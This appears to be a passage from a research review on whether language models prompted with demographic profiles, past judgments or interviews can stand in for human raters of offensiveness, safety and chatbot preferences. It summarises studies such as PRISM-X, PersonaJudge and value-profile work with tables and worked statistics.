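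The test was hard to pass, because DICES-350 has only about 22 of these raters per racial group. If two groups of 22 held identical views about a conversation that splits people evenly, the difference between their observed rates would still have a standard deviation of

√(0.25/22 + 0.25/22) ≈ 0.15,

or 15 percentage points. Even perfect knowledge of the groups would therefore have earned a correlation well below 1. The result gives no sign that GPT-4 knew the differences, but it doesn't rule out some knowledge of them.

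A later study, *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that models given demographic profiles reproduced group differences a little. It combined DICES with two datasets of offensive texts and prompted nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and open models with up to 122 billion parameters. Each model estimated how the general population would judge a text, then said whether a person with a given profile would be more likely to call it offensive, less likely, or neither. Given only the profile, the models answered "neither" in the vast majority of cases. Their answers reflected the groups' overall tendencies better when they first wrote out how the text might strike someone with that profile.

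Predicting how a group will react to a particular text is harder than predicting how strict it is overall. Wang and colleagues removed each group's overall tendency and checked whether the models predicted the direction of the remaining difference. The models beat chance by less than four percentage points, even on the texts with the largest differences. A simulated pool has to get these differences right to disagree about the same outputs that human annotators do.

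Results are similar when models state a distribution of answers to opinion surveys. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets, with one part limited to survey questions on which demographic groups differ. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than giving every option an equal share. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall. Models did worst on groups defined by religion or ideology, which are among the traits a developer would most want to represent in a pluralistic reward model.

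### What a profile does to a model's ratings

Occhipinti and colleagues also ran the most detailed test of whether a profile moves a model toward the group it names. For every text, they compared the same model's prediction with and without the profile against the same group's ratings:

Δs = s(with profile, group) − s(without profile, group).

A positive Δs means the profile brought the model closer to the group. Each profile specified one or two of four traits (gender, age, race and education), which gave about 268,000 comparisons per model.

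Profiles improved 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, they helped five, left two unchanged and hurt five, so the average effect was near zero. That average combines opposite effects on different groups. Profiles brought instruction-tuned models slightly closer to White annotators, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, but moved them further from Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest decline for any single trait was 0.033, for Black annotators.

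Most of the harm was on offensiveness, where the loss was 0.074 for Black annotators, 0.035 for both Asian annotators and women, and 0.087 for Black women. No minority profile caused a loss on politeness. Bigger models matched people better overall, but the correlation between model size and the effect of a profile was almost zero (0.016). Rewriting the profile as an interview, in which the model states its own race or age, made the effects on instruction-tuned models worse by 0.020 on average.

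To find out why, Occhipinti and colleagues compared how far each profile moved the ratings with how far the group differs from the average annotator. The figures below are on the scale from 0 to 1. The last row gives the profile slope defined earlier, calculated from these figures. A slope of 1 means that profiles move ratings as far as the groups deviate.

| Group | Offensiveness: people | Base models | Instruction-tuned | Politeness: people | Base models | Instruction-tuned |
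|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.054 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.022 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | −0.031 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.047 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.027 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.029 | +0.009 |
| Profile slope | 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

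The instruction-tuned models exaggerated group differences in offensiveness ratings. The Black profile raised their ratings by 0.080, about 50% more than the real difference of 0.052. The profile of a woman raised them by 0.039, although women's actual ratings barely differ from the average. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as a stereotype about who takes offense. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, but the Asian profile raised the ratings of both kinds of model.

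The slopes use averages over all the texts, so they test only whether a model reproduces how strict or lenient a group is in general. The offensiveness slope also depends mostly on Black annotators, because no other group deviates much.

The experiment provides limited evidence about simulated pools that judge chatbot responses. Its texts were tweets, comments and emails, and politeness in an email from a colleague has little to do with which chatbot response people prefer. The predictions also came from answer-letter probabilities, which Meister and colleagues had found to be the least accurate way to get a distribution from an instruction-tuned model. The same profiles might have a different effect if the model were asked to state the distribution instead.

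### Why base models gained

Profiles improved base models' alignment mostly because, without a profile, these models overestimated how offensive people find the comments. Most profiles lowered their ratings, which brought them closer to nearly everyone's. In instruction-tuned models, profiles tended to raise the ratings and move them further from people's. Across models and profiles, the correlation between the rise in the offensiveness rating and the change in alignment was −0.93.

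The same mechanism works in reverse for politeness. The models' average politeness rating was 0.38 without a profile, compared with 0.58 for people. Adding a profile usually raised the models' ratings, which improved alignment, even though only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually deviates.

Occhipinti and colleagues also tested whether base models gained from profiles only because their predictions are spread out. On a scale where 0 puts all the probability on one answer and 1 spreads it equally, base models averaged 0.92 and instruction-tuned models 0.27. A nearly flat prediction overlaps with almost any set of ratings, so a small change in its shape could raise the score without reflecting the group's views any better. They therefore gave credit only when a model's most likely answer was also the group's most common one. The base models' gain was 0.032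 under this scoring, up from 0.014, so profiles did make their top answer match the group's more often.

Base models also show some sign of distinguishing between groups. Measuring each shift against the average of the five profiles in the table removes any shift they share. On offensiveness, the slope then rises from 0.4 to 0.8 for base models and falls from 1.5 to 1.3 for instruction-tuned ones. By this measure, the differences between groups are roughly the right size in base models. On politeness, however, both slopes are still negative, at about −0.5.

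Instruction tuning is therefore a plausible cause of the exaggeration on offensiveness, since the comparison uses base and tuned versions of the same models. But it can't fully explain why profiles fail, because the base models were just as wrong about politeness.

### Hate speech and attacks on one's own group

*From Self to Other* (Piot and Parapar, 2026) tested three finer patterns in hate-speech labels: whether simulated groups disagree with each other as much as real ones do, whether their labels change when a comment attacks their own group, and whether they can predict another group's reaction. The simulated annotators were three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, prompted with one-line personas.

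The table shows agreement between paired groups, such as men and women, measured with Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In the last column, Llama predicts how the opposite group would label the comment.

| Groups | People | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Nemo | Qwen 3 | Llama 3.1, predicting the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
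| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Straight and gay | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

With personas, Llama and Qwen showed far more disagreement between groups than people do. Nemo came close to the human level on every pair except liberals and conservatives, and Piot and Parapar suggest that it may be the best calibrated of the settings they tried. But Nemo's personas had about zero agreement with the human majorities, ranging from −0.10 to −0.02 in the main comparisons. For example, its simulated men and women differed from each other about as often as real men and women did, but their labels had no useful relationship to the real ones.

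The human column, too, reflects more than group differences. The dataset averages only about three ratings per comment, so one group's "majority" can be a single person, and ordinary disagreement between individuals lowers the agreement between groups.

Black annotators agreed with everyone else more on comments that attacked Black people (0.67) than on other comments (0.47). White annotators agreed with everyone else less on comments that attacked White people (0.31) than on other comments (0.51). With Llama, agreement rose for the Black persona, from 0.19 to 0.27, as it did for Black annotators, but it also rose for the White persona, from 0.17 to 0.25. The other two models showed little or no consistent effect.

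Llama matched human labels much better when it was asked to predict another group's views than when it labeled comments in character. When it labeled comments as a man, its agreement with the women's majority was 0.17. When the prompt told it that it was a man and asked what women would think, agreement rose to 0.44. Most of this gain came from labeling hate speech more accurately for everyone, since agreement with the majority of all annotators also rose, from 0.17 to 0.37. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the model has information about how women differ that it doesn't use when playing a character. The labels it predicted for men and women also agreed more than those of real men and women, 0.86 compared with 0.65. Piot and Parapar acknowledge that such high agreement may come from erasing real differences.

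### How much disagreement lies between groups

Even a perfect simulation of every demographic group would miss most of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in each text's ratings a single demographic trait could explain, correcting for the small number of raters. The maximum was 1.7% in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN (a dataset of Reddit comments) and 6.2% in D3CODE (which has raters from many countries). Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two raters from different groups, and overall agreement was 63% to 71%.

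A small share of variance can correspond to a noticeable gap between groups, as in the earlier example of two groups. If two equal groups split evenly overall, a share of 1.7% corresponds to a gap of 13 percentage points, and a share of 6.2% to a gap of 25 points. A developer who wants separate scores for groups may care a great deal about a gap of that size. Several traits together could explain more of the variance than one, but more detailed profiles leave fewer people to check them against.

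Hu and Collier found in 2024 that demographics account for only a small part of the variation between annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues reported in 2023 that adding annotators' demographics to a model did not significantly improve its predictions of their individual ratings. They warned of the ecological fallacy, which is inferring what one person thinks from the average of their group. Movva and colleagues found a similar pattern in chatbot safety ratings, where agreement with GPT-4 varied more among individual Asian men than among the raters as a whole.

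Demographics can still be useful for estimating averages. The expected squared error in predicting the average rating of n people is

error = (error in the predicted average)² + σ² / n,

where σ² is the variation between people that their profiles can't explain. For one person, σ² is usually much larger than anything a profile could improve. With 50 people it shrinks to a fiftieth of its size, and a better estimate of the group becomes visible. This helps explain why studies that score individual predictions tend to find that profiles do nothing, while studies of group averages sometimes find a benefit.

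### Stereotypes and flattened groups

Critics of personas say that models exaggerate the differences between groups and that they erase the differences within them. The best-known version of the second criticism comes from a 2025 paper by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, which argues that language models standing in for human participants misportray and "flatten" identity groups.

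One comment in the offensiveness data, a profane attack on politicians who tell women what they can do with their bodies, shows how flattening happens. Of four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose the top. Given a woman's profile, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost nothing on the top half of the scale. It matched the women's most common answer but largely missed the others. Suchecki and Florès found the same pattern in European survey answers. They also found exaggerated differences between profiles, which made up for part of the lost variance. A pluralistic reward model trained on simulated ratings like these would learn that a person's profile determines their rating.

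Personas can also match the wrong people. Sarumi and colleagues compared the labels of each Llama 2 persona with those of each human annotator. On abusive messages to chatbots, one persona, a white British woman, was the closest match for seven of the eight annotators, and six of the eight personas were not the closest match for anyone. On tweets about Brexit, the persona of a male Muslim migrant was most like two annotators from the Western comparison group. Llama 2 is an old and fairly small model, so newer ones may do better, but this comparison is easy to run wherever human ratings exist.

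Profiles that stereotype people can still make a group's simulated average more accurate. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), profiles brought five of seven models closer to the average values of the groups they named, raising the correlation by 0.029 to 0.269, but also made individuals less distinct. Such profiles may suit a reward model that needs a single average score per group, but not one that needs the spread of ratings within each group.

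### When profiles helped

Profiles helped most when a model did poorly without them. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, the models furthest from people's values without a profile gained the most from one. The same pattern appeared in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), where a small Gemma model (4 billion parameters) rated the safety of AI-generated images. Its rank correlation with the ratings of demographic groups was 0.024 without demographic information and 0.23 with it. The second figure includes runs in which the prompt also contained example ratings, so the profiles may not account for all of the improvement, which the paper calls small and inconsistent.

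Short demographic profiles matched human ratings better than long ones. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available traits on five tasks with five open models. On toxicity, four of the five models did best with one to three traits. Mistral 7B's agreement with human ratings rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the profile gave sexual or gender minority status and political affiliation. No model did best with all eight traits. On politeness, four models did best with no profile, and adding race lowered one Llama model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252. On offensiveness, race was the only trait that helped, and only in two models.

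These gains are probably overstated. Eight traits can form 255 combinations, and the best of 255 noisy scores will usually beat a single baseline even if no profile has any real effect. A developer would have to choose the traits on one set of texts and test them on another. The finding about race also comes from the same offensiveness dataset that Occhipinti and colleagues used, and they found that race profiles brought instruction-tuned models closer to White annotators and further from Black ones. A score that pools all annotators can improve even when the model matches a minority group less well.

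Kamruzzaman and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which traits would help when included in a profile. How strongly a trait influenced human ratings did not predict this. Profiles worked better when the groups within a trait, such as liberals and conservatives, responded to the same words in similar ways. If this pattern holds, part of the benefit can't come from reproducing differences between groups, because the benefit is greatest where those differences are small.

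In the study by Wang and colleagues, demographic profiles improved predictions of average ratings but not of individual ones. Prompted models predicted about 59% of individual ratings correctly with or without a profile. For the average over all of a text's raters, profiles reduced the mean squared error from 0.191 to 0.132, and explicit reasoning about the profile reduced it slightly further, to 0.128. For averages within demographic groups, profiles reduced the error from 0.263 to 0.230, and adding reasoning gave no further improvement (0.235).

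Oddly, profiles helped more with the whole population than with the groups they describe. One likely reason is that a model without profiles gets the same prompt for every rater of a text, so its yes-or-no answers are mostly the same and their average is near 0 or 1. Profiles vary the prompt, which moves the average toward the middle, where human averages often are. The models' direct estimates of public opinion also became less extreme. Without profiles, the models estimated that fewer than 10% of people would object for 37% of the texts. With profiles, that share of texts fell to about 26%, closer to the true share of 17%.

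Other tests on DICES provide less evidence about whether personas match real groups. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) found that persona ratings alone did not give valid estimates of the average human rating, but the study deliberately varied the quality of the personas to test a statistical correction. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) had models rate DICES prompts under different demographic profiles and counted it as a success when the profile made little difference. In a pool meant to reproduce group disagreement, the profile should change the ratings wherever real groups disagree.

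A developer could compare each group's ratings with predictions made using a different group's profile. This control would help show whether a profile improves predictions through knowledge of the group or through a general correction. If a White man's profile brings a model as close to Black women's ratings as their own profile does, the improvement does not come from knowledge specific to Black women.

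## Whether a simulated rater can stand in for a particular person

A developer who wants separate reward scores for individuals needs simulated raters that judge as those particular people would. The most direct test is *PRISM-X*, in which GPT-4o ranked chatbots while playing several hundred real people. Other researchers gave models more information about each person, such as past ratings, spoken explanations or a two-hour interview. Only some of this evidence concerns chatbot responses, and the rest concerns hate speech, other short texts and opinion surveys. The models tested range from GPT-4 in 2024 to Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026.

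### 530 people and their simulated doubles

In September 2025, *PRISM-X* had 530 returning PRISM participants from 52 countries compare four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 chatbot without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary instruction-tuned model. The researchers fine-tuned a second on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants, and a third on the same preferences plus a learned code for each participant, which let it adapt to the individual. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt.

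Each participant did four trials: one on any subject, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional well-being. In each trial, they sent one opening message to all four chatbots, chatted with them side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them and then rated each from 0 to 100.

GPT-4o simulated each participant using the profile the person had supplied two years earlier. In the easier task, it read the person's four real conversations and ranked them. In the harder task, it received the same instructions as the person, held its own four conversations and ranked those. Outdated profiles probably don't explain its errors, since 92% of participants agreed that their old statement about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

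The simulation reproduced the overall results almost exactly. The researchers summarized the rankings with a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings and scores each chatbot by its chance of finishing first. In the human rankings, the individually fine-tuned chatbot scored 0.31, the one trained on pooled preferences 0.30, the ordinary model 0.22 and the prompted one 0.17. The simulated scores correlated with these at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and at 0.98 when it held conversations of its own. A correlation across only four scores is weak evidence, but the typical error was also small, about 0.01. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it reversed the top two chatbots, which were nearly tied in the human rankings.

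The simulation was much less accurate about individuals. The researchers checked how often GPT-4o picked the person's favorite, and they compared whole rankings with Kendall's tau. Four chatbots make six pairs. If two rankings put C of the pairs in the same order and D in the opposite order, then

τ = (C − D) / 6.

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0. A simulated ranking that gets four pairs right and two wrong scores 0.33.

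| Ranking compared with the person's own | Favorite matched | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| The most popular order, for everyone | about 31% | about 0.18 |
| GPT-4o after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's own 0–100 ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

The figures for the most popular order can be calculated from the published scores and the chatbots' chances of beating one another. Using that order for everyone would have identified people's favorites about as often as GPT-4o did after its own conversations, and would have put 59% of pairs in the right order, compared with GPT-4o's 56%. The comparison slightly favors the fixed order, because finding the most popular order requires human data.

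GPT-4o did better than the fixed order when it read the real conversations, but the gain in pairs was small, from 59% to 61%. Those conversations included the person's own messages, which could show how they had reacted to each chatbot, and a simulated rater judging new responses doesn't have those clues. Every version of the simulation used a profile, so the results can't show how much the profile contributed. Letting GPT-4o continue from the person's real opening message didn't help, as it still found the favorite only about 32% of the time.

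The human figures in the last row come from a single session, not a repeat test. Participants ranked the chatbots and then rated the same conversations, and the researchers converted the ratings into a second ranking. Participants could remember their first ranking, which would raise the agreement between the two. Imprecise use of the rating scale would lower it. The 68.8% is also a poor benchmark for the version in which GPT-4o held its own conversations, because people judged the same conversations both times. If they had talked to the four chatbots again, some would probably have chosen a different favorite.

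### Right totals from wrong individuals

Accurate totals are compatible with almost no knowledge of individuals. Suppose 100 people have favorites that split 31, 30, 22 and 17 among the four chatbots. Write each person's favorite on a card, shuffle the cards and deal them back as simulated answers. The totals are still exactly right, but the chance that a card matches the person who receives it is about

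0.31² + 0.30² + 0.22² + 0.17² ≈ 0.26.

That is barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

GPT-4o shared several broad preferences with the participants. Both tended to rank a chatbot first when its conversation was longer, more specific and more flattering, and to about the same degree. The two fine-tuned chatbots wrote about 300 characters more per conversation than the others and scored higher on flattery and specificity. A judge with average preferences could therefore put the four chatbots in roughly the right order without any information about the person it was simulating.

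GPT-4o's sensitivity to presentation order also distorted individual predictions far more than totals. The researchers shuffled the chatbots' positions in every trial, so each position should have won about 25% of the time. Among people, the shares ranged from 23% to 29%. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, the first position won 34% of the time and the last 15%. When it held its own conversations, the first won 45% and the last 7%, despite an instruction in the prompt not to let the order influence its ranking. Because shuffling gives each chatbot an equal share of the good positions, this bias can only pull the total scores closer together, but it can decide the winner of a single trial.

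This order bias affects how much a simulated pool appears to disagree. Simulated raters who all see the responses in the same order will agree too often, but if the order varies, some will disagree only because of it. The researchers recommend shuffling the order, which keeps the bias from skewing the totals. A developer who needs labels for individuals would do better to show each simulated rater the same responses in several orders and average the results.

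### Narrower topics and unnatural users

When GPT-4o generated the conversation topics, they tended to be general policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only people raised certain other topics, including abortion, Israel and Palestine, UK immigration, and events after GPT-4o's training data ended. Simulated users' messages were also much more alike than people's messages. The difference was largest for emotional well-being, where human conversations varied most and simulated ones were similar to each other.

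Because GPT-4o's prompts cover a narrower range of topics, a developer who used it to write both the prompts and the ratings would collect few judgments on the subjects that divide people most, however well it simulated each rater.

The simulated users' style was unnatural too. GPT-5.4 scored messages from 1 to 10, and simulated users averaged 2.3 for naturalness, compared with 7.3 for real users. Simulated users also flattered the chatbots more (3.4 versus 1.2) and repeated their profiles word for word more often (3.6 versus 1.4). The chatbots flattered simulated users more than real ones and expressed stronger opinions to them.

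Style matters less than topic for most simulated annotator pools because they only rate finished responses. It becomes important when simulated users talk to the chatbot themselves, because they then judge different responses from the ones a real person would have received.

### What a written profile contributes

An earlier test on the original PRISM data suggests that much of a simulated rater's accuracy does not depend on information about the person. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave GPT-4 a participant's profile and asked which of two responses that person preferred. GPT-4 was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was still right about 73% of the time when the profile contained only the person's religion, which the researchers had picked as an unimportant detail. They attribute this to large differences in quality between the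 responses, which make the preferred one obvious whoever is judging.

GPT-4 was more accurate when it reported high certainty, but selecting for certainty didn't solve this problem. With the full profile, it reported a certainty of at least 80 out of 100 on 12% of PRISM pairs and was right on 91% of them. With religion alone, it was that certain on a similar number of pairs and was right on 88%. A developer who kept only the confident predictions would mostly keep pairs with an obvious winner and discard those on which people are likely to differ.

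People find this task hard as well. Dong and colleagues gave crowd workers the profiles of 300 respondents to US opinion surveys and asked them to guess how each had answered a question with two options. The majority vote of three workers was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. Profiles like these may not contain enough information to identify one person's answer, in which case a better model would not help much.

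### Past judgments and the reasons for them

A person's earlier judgments are a better guide to their taste than a profile is. In *PersonaJudge*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each annotator made 100 judgments per task, choosing one response or "neutral". The researchers set 60 aside for testing and drew one to eight examples from the other 40 to put in the prompt. Some prompts also included the annotator's spoken explanations, recorded as they watched a replay of their work. Others included a log of clicks and reading times.

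The table gives average accuracy across four models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%.

| Information about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past judgments and click logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
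| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

The best setup gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight of a person's past judgments, each with an explanation. It beat the same model without personal data by 9.9 percentage points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. Gains leveled off after about four examples, so a developer wouldn't need many per person, but explanations took about five times as long to collect as click logs. Examples from a different annotator helped far less, which is good evidence that the models used something specific to the person. The study didn't test demographic profiles, so it can't show how much better past judgments are.

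These gains are small in practice. He and colleagues acknowledge that the method does no better than always predicting the annotator's most frequent answer. One possible reason is that they balanced the examples between neutral answers and preferences where they could, which would hide how often each annotator chose "neutral". That rate varied between annotators and was fairly stable. Among the ten people who did both tasks, the correlation between their rates on the two tasks was 0.73.

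The method was weakest when an annotator disagreed with the group. On the 20% to 23% of items where this happened, it predicted the annotator's exact answer about 36% of the time, only slightly above the 33% for random guessing. Annotators who often disagreed with the group were also harder to simulate overall, especially on helpfulness, where the correlation between an annotator's rate of disagreement and the method's accuracy for that annotator was −0.68. A pool built this way would be least accurate for the raters who contribute most to the disagreement.

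### Known raters and new ones

With enough ratings from each person, a developer can train a model to predict that person's ratings instead of putting examples in a prompt. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict five kinds of ratings: the safety of the DICES-350 conversations, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, and the intimacy and sentiment of tweets. Each training example contained the text, either alone or with four of the annotator's demographic traits, an arbitrary ID number for the annotator, or both.

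Demographics improved predictions on new texts a little, and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number did not improve them further. An ID number carries no information in itself, so the model must have learned each annotator's habits from their ratings. The training data averaged about 29 to 35 ratings per annotator on four of the tasks and 244 on chatbot safety.

Even the small gain from demographics seems to have come from recognizing individuals. It was largest for annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so that the traits worked like an ID number. Annotators with common combinations showed no consistent gain. When Orlikowski and colleagues tested the model on people it had never seen, demographics and, as one would expect, ID numbers gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

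ID numbers also helped the model reproduce disagreement. On the half of the texts that divided annotators most, its predicted ratings came closer to the real distribution with ID numbers than with demographics or the text alone. On every task except offensiveness, it predicted ratings for these texts almost as well as for the ones people agreed about. Learning individual habits can therefore capture some of the variation within groups that demographic profiles miss. But the model can only predict further ratings from people who have already rated texts, so a developer still has to recruit a representative group of annotators.

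*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict the ratings of people who weren't in the training data. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads some of a rater's past ratings and writes a short description of the values behind them, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model, Gemma 2 9B, learns from other raters' data to predict ratings from such descriptions. The method needs some ratings from each new rater, but it doesn't require retraining the second model.

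To compare kinds of information, the researchers measured how much each one reduced the model's prediction error on new raters:

information in R = (average loss without R) − (average loss with R).

The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the answer the person chose. Past ratings reduced it most. The written value profiles kept more than 70% of that reduction on all four large datasets. Demographics gave little or no significant benefit for hate speech or the DICES safety ratings, but did better than value profiles on a US opinion survey, where party and ideology predict many answers. On average, the profiles drew on half of each person's ratings, or about 20 for hate speech and 200 for DICES. The study's PRISM results were too noisy to support firm conclusions because the dataset had only about six comparisons per participant.

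A few types of rater accounted for much of the variation in the DICES ratings. Sorting raters into two value profiles, roughly the tolerant and the sensitive, kept 60% of the useful information. With four profiles, demographic groups were spread almost evenly across them. A developer could simulate much of this disagreement with a few well-chosen descriptions, but couldn't use census data to tell how many people fit each one.

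Sorensen and colleagues also built a simulated pool from 100 value profiles and used it to predict how often two raters would agree about each item. On three datasets that did not involve chatbot ratings, the predictions explained less than 20% of the variation in agreement between human raters. Each item had only about five human raters, so the measured agreement is noisy and the figure understates how good the predictions were.

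### Two hours of interview

A long interview can reveal more about a person than a short profile, but the evidence here concerns survey answers, not ratings of chatbot responses. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 receives different kinds of information about each person and predicts their answers to 150 questions. When the prompt includes a person's survey answers, it leaves out their answers to the questions being predicted.

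In the last column of the table, 0% means a method does no better than giving everyone the most common answer, and 100% means it matches people's own consistency after two weeks.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None: the most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
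| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Same, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 79% |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The fine-tuned model was the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. With demographics alone, fine-tuning reached only 62.2%, so most of the improvement depended on having more information about each person.

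The first version of the study became known for a more impressive figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) recounts that interview-based simulations were about 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, and demographic ones about 70%. These percentages divide a simulation's accuracy by people's consistency, which is reasonable but raises every method's score. In the current data, giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on that scale (59.3 / 79.5), and interview-based simulations score 87%.

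Combining interviews and survey answers also closed 57% of the gap in variation between demographic simulations and real people. The same information did not improve predictions of behavior in economic games played for real money. The average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.21 for people's own repeated choices. An interview about someone's life may therefore predict their opinions on politics and religion without predicting which chatbot response they would choose.

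### Whether stronger simulators would do better

*PRISM-X* describes giving GPT-4o a written profile as a "relatively naive paradigm", though a common one, and acknowledges that its results do not show the best that simulation can do. It points to newer methods, including profiles with hundreds of details and simulators trained by reinforcement learning to match real people's behavior.

Park and colleagues provide indirect evidence on what a stronger model alone would achieve. Claude Opus 5.5 is far more capable than GPT-4o, but with only demographics or a person's short self-description, it barely beat guessing the most common answer. The main limit seems to have been too little information about the person. A stronger model might gain more from PRISM profiles, which are also short but include a statement of how the person wants an AI to behave. That statement is more relevant to rating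 chatbots than a self-description is to most survey questions.

In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues instead that much of the failure comes from asking instruction-tuned models to play a user, when their training has suppressed the variety that real users show. Kang proposes having a base model continue from a long first-person life story. This brought simulated answers to Pew surveys closer to the real distributions than earlier persona methods did. But base models also wrote the life stories, which Kang matched to survey respondents by demographics, so the method simulates plausible people rather than particular ones.

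The direct way to settle this is to run newer simulators on the same people, and *PRISM-X* has released matched human and simulated data for that purpose.

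## Patterns of answers across many survey questions

Two pools can have the same split of answers on every question and still contain different kinds of people. Suppose each pool has 100 people, who answer yes or no to two questions: whether a chatbot should keep its answers brief, and whether it should avoid giving moral advice. Both questions split 50/50 in both pools. In one pool, each person gives the same answer to both questions, while in the other, the two answers are unrelated.

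| Brief answers? | Avoid moral advice? | People, if answers agree | People, if answers are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50 | 25 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 25 |
| No | No | 50 | 25 |

The pools are identical on each question taken separately, with a total variation distance of 0. Over combinations of answers, the distance is ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. A developer could serve everyone in the pool where each person's answers agree with two versions of a chatbot, but would need four for the other pool. With 20 such questions, the first pool would still need only two versions, while the second would need more than a million.

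Survey researchers have studied this property closely because they ask each person many questions and want to know which opinions go together. The experiments in this section therefore use opinion surveys and questionnaires, not ratings of model outputs. The models range from GPT-3, released in 2020, to models from 2026.

### Where a simulated pool's correlations come from

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, point out that most studies ask a model each question separately. If the prompt contains only a profile, a simulated person's answer to one question then has no influence on their answer to the next. The covariance of two answers, which measures how far they vary together, has two parts:

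Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = (average covariance among people with the same profile) + (covariance of the profiles' average answers).

Separate calls make answers independent within each profile, so only differences between profiles can make answers correlate. In the earlier example, two equal groups preferred response 1 at rates of 0.7 and 0.5. If the groups have the same rates on a second pair of responses, the difference between them produces a correlation of only 0.01 / 0.24 ≈ 0.04 between people's choices on the two pairs. If the model exaggerates the rates to 0.9 and 0.3, the correlation becomes 0.09 / 0.24 ≈ 0.38. Correlations in a simulated pool can therefore be too weak, because its members have no tastes beyond their profiles, or too strong, because the model exaggerates what the profiles imply.

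### The evidence from GPT-3

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, proposed four criteria for a faithful simulated sample:

- Readers can't tell its texts from human ones.
- Readers can infer a respondent's background from the answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the profile in the prompt.
- Ideas, demographics and behavior are related to one another as they are in human data.

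They set no numerical thresholds and recommended looking for repeated support across many data sources and groups.

The test of the criteria about readers used lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans, some written by GPT-3 and some by people. Another 2,873 people judged the lists. They thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, while random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

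The next test used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters. GPT-3 received each respondent's profile, including party and ideology, and completed a sentence about how the person had voted. It matched the person's reported vote 85% of the time for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, although its training data ended in 2019. For strong partisans, it was right 97% of the time in all three years. For independents who leaned toward neither party, it was right 59%, 62% and 53% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict.

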